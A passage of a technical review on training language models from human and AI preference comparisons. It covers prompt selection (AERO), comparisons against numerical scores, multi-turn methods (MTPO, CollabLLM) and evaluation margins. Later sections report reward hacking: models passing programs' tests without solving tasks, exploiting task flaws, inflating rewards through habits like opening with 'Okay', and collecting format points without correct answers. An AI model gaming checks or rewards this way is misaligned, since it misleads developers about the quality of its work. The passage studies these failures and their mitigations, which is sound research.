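With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the system matched offline training on 200,000. This tenfold reduction comes from the whole system, not just the choice of pairs. The model and its reward estimate were updated after every 64 comparisons, and a small positive constant in each training signal prevented the collapse that had ended earlier online runs. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, as DPO does, but couldn't make it competitive.

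The projected thousandfold reduction in comparisons, from a billion with offline training to a million, comes from extending a fitted two-parameter curve. The billion is 5,000 times as many comparisons as the experiments tested for offline training. The experiments used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro in place of people and sampled its choices from the Bradley–Terry model.

### Which prompts need a rater?

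For some prompts, the reward model's answer may already be good enough. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use disagreement within an ensemble of reward models to decide which prompts these are. The language model writes 20 responses to each prompt, and each reward model votes for the response it scores highest. AERO measures how evenly the votes are spread and uses this to split each batch of prompts into high- and low-disagreement groups.

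When the ensemble members disagree strongly about a prompt, the rater compares two responses to it. The first is the response that a randomly drawn member scores highest, and the second is the one whose reward gap to the first is most uncertain, much like the leader and challenger in a top-two rule. For the other prompts, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. These labels are used to train the language model but never the ensemble, which would otherwise be trained on its own errors.

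On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, AERO scored 44.39% on AlpacaEval 2 with 18,300 comparisons from the rater. SEA, an earlier method that also selects informative pairs, scored 44.36% with 27,300, and online DPO scored 40.47% with 38,400. Each score comes from a single run. In three runs on a smaller Llama model, randomly choosing the same share of prompts to send to the rater gave lower average win rates than AERO at every budget, so choosing the right prompts helps.

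AERO also discards pairs that the ensemble predicts are close to a coin toss, roughly those with predicted win rates between 29% and 71%. Zhao and Jun's rule would still select many of these pairs, so the two rules differ when all ensemble members predict a near-tie. They agree when members confidently predict different winners. Discarding near-ties makes sense if the goal is a good policy, but removing this filter made only a small difference in the experiments. The rater in those experiments was a reward model that always chose the response with the higher score, so its answers were consistent even on close pairs. People's answers on such pairs are much noisier, so the filter may matter more with human raters.

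## When do comparisons suit post-training better than numerical scores?

Instead of using comparisons, developers of language models could ask raters for scores or have a program check the answers. The usual argument for comparisons is that people compare more reliably than they score. Agnihotri and colleagues add that satisfaction with a conversation often emerges late, that only the final model matters, and that comparisons are a more robust signal than a learned reward model, which is prone to reward hacking. The reliability advantage is real, but its size varies a lot between tasks. The points about conversations and the final model are often true, but they apply to scores too.

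### Comparing and scoring the same things

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gave each of seven tasks to 100 people. They randomly assigned each person to compare the items in pairs or score them one by one. They then checked how often the scores put two consecutive items in the wrong order.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
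|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

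The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "errors" are disagreements between raters. In every task, people who compared made fewer errors than people who scored, even though scores in principle contain at least as much information, since they can be ranked. People evidently don't compare two things by scoring each one first. The advantage of comparing was smallest for taglines, the task most similar to judging a chatbot's writing.

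Experts also agreed more when comparing than when scoring. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 experts judged Chinese paintings by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. The comparisons provided more data, since each expert's ranking of 50 paintings on one quality came from 612 comparisons but only 50 scores. The advantage remained with equal numbers of judgements, although comparing still meant looking at twice as many paintings.

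Language models also seem to compare better than they score. In *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026), models judged people's emotional reactions to news. A scale built from five models' comparisons agreed with human ratings 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points more often than direct scores did.

Comparisons of chatbot output are quite noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, a rater who picks the better response 80% of the time would repeat their choice 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Raters repeated their preference 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". Experts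 also disagree with each other. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time on average.

### Two trajectories per answer

Measures of effort should account for the two trajectories a person has to judge in each comparison. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that people gave 14.03 ratings per minute but only 8.7 comparisons. Those comparisons covered 17.4 trajectories, so people who compared judged more trajectories per minute. But each comparison gives at most one bit of information, while a rating on a five-point scale gives up to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. Participants also found rating less demanding and less frustrating. A rating can also show that two trajectories are both bad, which a comparison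 can't.

The extra bits in a score are useful only if the score is accurate enough. Shah and colleagues prove that the error falls at the same rate for both methods as the number of answers grows, so which method is better depends on how noisy the answers are. Suppose scores have normally distributed errors, and a comparison records only which of two scores is higher. For two items of nearly equal quality, the comparison keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information the scores contain about the gap between them. A comparison is therefore more informative than two scores only if the standard deviation of its noise is below about 80% of that of the noise in the difference between the scores.

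If all pairs in a task had the same gap, the error rates in the table would give a noise ratio of 0.59 for circles and 0.85 for ages. On closely matched pairs, one comparison would then give 1.8 times as much information as two scores for circles, but only 0.89 times as much for ages. But people compared the ages in the photographs in 44% of the time that scoring them took, so comparing still gave about twice as much information per minute. Scores do better on pairs that are far apart, because nearly every comparison of such a pair has the same result.

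Scores also become more useful when there are many candidates, since one score places a trajectory relative to all the others. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) therefore combines scores with comparisons. Its method can use scores first to find the good candidates, then rely more on comparisons to separate the best ones. This suits best-policy identification, where the exact ranking of bad policies doesn't matter.

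Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, tested ratings against comparisons on six simulated robot tasks. All methods received the same number of answers, so the comparison methods required judging twice as many trajectories. R4, the paper's rating method, still achieved higher final returns than all the others on four tasks. But a program computed every answer from the true reward without error, which removes the main advantage of comparisons. In a separate small study, eight people rated trajectories, using between 4 and 12 rating levels and often giving different ratings to trajectories with similar returns. R4 still performed well, but the participants made no comparisons, so the study doesn't show which kind of feedback is better.

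### Judging a whole conversation

Most preference training treats a conversation as a series of separate replies. *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) describes the simplest version, which trains the model only on the last reply and uses the earlier conversation as context. This doesn't reward the model for asking a question that would improve a later answer.

Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, have the rater compare complete conversations instead. Their algorithm, MTPO (multi-turn preference optimization), looks for the von Neumann winner, with a penalty for moving far from a reference model μ. For each possible reply y to a conversation x, it estimates Q(x, y), the chance that the finished conversation will beat another one by the current model, minus the expected penalty. It then updates the model π according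 to

π_new(y | x) ∝ μ(y | x)^(αη) · π(y | x)^(1 − αη) · e^(ηQ(x, y)),

where α sets the strength of the penalty and η the size of the update. A reply that looks unhelpful on its own becomes more likely if it tends to lead to winning conversations. The competing conversation starts from the beginning, so the model also learns whether it should have got into this situation at all. In the tabular case, with exact values of Q, MTPO provably converges to the von Neumann winner of the penalized game.

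In the main experiment, one small language model played a teacher and another played a student. Gemini Ultra, a much larger model, compared the lessons. Two of the three methods in the table learned a reward model from comparisons of either single replies or whole lessons. The third is a variant of MTPO.

| Match | Win rate of the first, 770 million parameters | Win rate of the first, 3 billion parameters |
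|---|---|---|
| Reward from whole lessons against reward from single replies | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO against reward from single replies | 72% | over 90% |
| MTPO against reward from whole lessons | 71% | 86% |

Lang's team also tried comparing single replies by continuing the lesson from each one and judging the two endings. This did no better than judging the replies directly, possibly because the continuations came from an early version of the teacher and became misleading as the teacher changed.

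A second task tested how much a learner loses by seeing comparisons instead of numbers. A model played a car dealer trying to get the highest price. Training on the prices gave an average result of 58.4, while MTPO, which saw only comparisons based on those prices, reached 57.1. The loss is small, but the learner could get as many simulated comparisons as it needed.

The main benefit in these experiments came from judging whole conversations, which a numerical score can do too. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate reply after a simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns. The score combines task success with a language model's rating of the interaction and subtracts a penalty for length. One version of the method then pairs high-scoring replies with low-scoring ones and trains on the pairs with DPO, so the comparisons come from the scores rather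 than from people and serve only as a training format.

On conversations about maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model was 12.5% accurate with a prompt that encouraged it to ask questions, and 16.5% accurate after training with CollabLLM. In a study of 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%. The user study is stronger evidence for training on whole conversations than the experiments with simulated teachers and dealers, because real users judged the result.

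However, users can be satisfied or disappointed before a conversation ends. *Expectation Confirmation Preference Optimization for Multi-Turn Conversational Recommendation Agent* (2025) assumes that users expect something specific from each reply, and has a simulated user identify where a conversation disappointed them. Feedback on single turns also helps with credit assignment, but it can be expensive. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) notes that earlier projects used up to 800,000 human labels to judge steps in mathematical reasoning. It adds that such successes depend on being able to verify the steps, which is not possible in the same way for a clarifying question.

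Raters may partly make up for this by imagining what comes next. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by how they expect it to continue and by what the model could have done instead. A rater might approve of a good clarifying question immediately, but only if they correctly predict where it will lead.

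### When mistakes during training count

Simple regret doesn't count mistakes made during training, whatever form the feedback takes, so it is a poor measure when a system learns from live users. Suppose exploration lowers the return of each of a million live conversations by 0.1 and improves the final model by 0.01 per conversation. The gain exceeds the loss only after the final model has had ten million conversations. If developers replace the model before then, users would have been better off without the exploration. Averages can also hide serious harm to a few people, and slightly better replies for everyone else don't undo that harm. Showing a live user two replies limits the damage, because only one has to be good, but the user then has to read both.

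### Reward hacking without a reward model

PSPL and DPO both estimate a reward from comparisons, although DPO does so without a separate reward model. Either can therefore learn the wrong reward where data are scarce.

In the earlier example, the reference model writes responses A, B and C 90%, 9% and 1% of the time. If raters only compare A with B, and B's reward is higher by 1, then with β = 1 the DPO loss is lowest whenever the model writes B 0.27 times as often as A. This is true of a model that writes A 78% of the time, B 21% and C 1%, and also of one that writes A 8% of the time, B 2% and C 90%. The loss is the same for both, even if C is nonsense. A separate reward model would also have to guess C's reward, but a developer who uses one can penalize the trained model directly for writing C too often, whereas the DPO loss depends only on the responses in the data.

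Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found this kind of failure in practice. They trained models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize online posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. As the models moved away from the reference model, their win rates first rose and then fell, with GPT-4 as the judge. Under a weak penalty, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The results followed a formula that other researchers had found for separate reward models:

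R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are fitted constants. The gain is largest at d = e^(a/b − 1) and disappears at e times that distance, where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. Larger models and IPO suffered less. For DPO, a model's accuracy at predicting which response raters preferred said little about the quality of its own summaries.

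*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), however, trained with DPO over several rounds, improving the responses in between, and saw no consistent sign of reward hacking on general benchmarks. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also points to χPO, a variant of DPO with a guarantee against over-optimization, though the guarantee still depends on how well the data cover the policy that χPO is compared with. A strict penalty is not a complete solution either, since *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that conservative offline training can make reward hacking worse when the model later learns online.

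Separate reward models still fail in the same way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps using reward models fitted to human preferences, one for counselling replies and one for short stories. Both rewards kept rising, but the score on a separate counselling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37, and the score on a writing benchmark fell from 58.9 to 54.8. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic".

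These habits show a limit of comparing single responses. Beginning most replies with "Okay" is a problem, but a rater can't see the repetition from one pair. A single reply that begins this way is fine, and the rater may have good reason to prefer it.

Baldo and colleagues therefore have another language model read 32 responses every five training steps and look for habits that the reward model seems to reward. The language model describes each habit, and a judge subtracts 0.5 from the reward of every response that shows it. With these penalties, the final scores were 3.80 and 60.5, higher than the best scores without them. Neither training on several turns of conversation nor retraining the reward model on the discovered habits was enough to prevent reward hacking.

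### When a program can check the answer

A program can often check whether an answer in mathematics or code is correct. Baldo and colleagues report that such checkable rewards are now standard and allow much longer training than preference models. A common training method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's own. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct, each correct one gets 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25, so the model shifts towards the correct ones. If all 16 are wrong, every response gets zero and the model doesn't change. But when a rater has to choose between two wrong solutions, the choice always makes one of them more likely, possibly the more convincing one.

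Models can exploit checks as well. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), several models learned to pass a program's tests without properly solving the task. The behavior carried over to a different set of programming problems, where one model produced such solutions 4% of the time before training and 41% afterwards. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two DeepSeek models with the same base. V3, which mainly learned from examples, exploited flaws in the tasks less than 1% of the time, while R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement learning, did so 12% to 16% of the time. Their whole post-training differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

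Checks are also unavailable for many tasks, such as customer service, education and decisions that affect safety (examples from Kim and colleagues). In such cases developers often use rubrics, lists of criteria that a language model applies to each response. Baldo's team cites the laboratories DeepSeek and Kimi as examples. A rubric covers only the criteria its writers thought to include, so comparisons remain useful for judging other qualities.

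Human comparisons can also be used to develop rubrics. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* used the experts' comparisons of research reports to train a model that writes criteria for each request. On new pairs of reports, scoring by these criteria matched the experts' choice 65.7% of the time.

Adding different signals into a single score can cause new problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that earned points for correct answers and further points for searching, citing sources and following a format. Reward and accuracy both rose at first, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, because the model could earn the further points without answering correctly. Allowing longer responses didn't help. A developer could remove this shortcut by awarding the further points only when the answer is correct.

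### No certificate for the final model

Practice differs from the theory in using batched answers and AI raters, and also in how training ends. Some algorithms in the theory stop once they can certify their policy. Developers of models with billions of parameters can't list the policies that might still be best or calculate how uncertain each one is, so they train for a fixed number of steps and choose a version that does well on separate tests.

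Those tests are often too small to separate good models. *Command A* (2025), a report on a model from the company Cohere, describes human evaluations with 800 prompts. Raters score two models' answers from 1 to 5, then say which one they prefer and whether it is slightly or much better. The scale helps raters feel confident about their answers, but counting only wins, losses and ties ranks the models the same way.

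With 800 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, ignoring ties. If two models are each compared with the same competitor on separate sets of 800 prompts, the margin for the difference between their win rates is about 5 points. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 19,000 comparisons per model. Choosing the best of many training checkpoints on the same 800 prompts also makes the winner look better than it is, since some of its lead will be luck.

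Dueling-bandit algorithms can certify the best candidate on a list, but Goldberger and Rudi note that these algorithms tend to need far more evaluations than a typical budget for human raters allows. The certificate would also cover only the models on the list, not a better policy that training never found.
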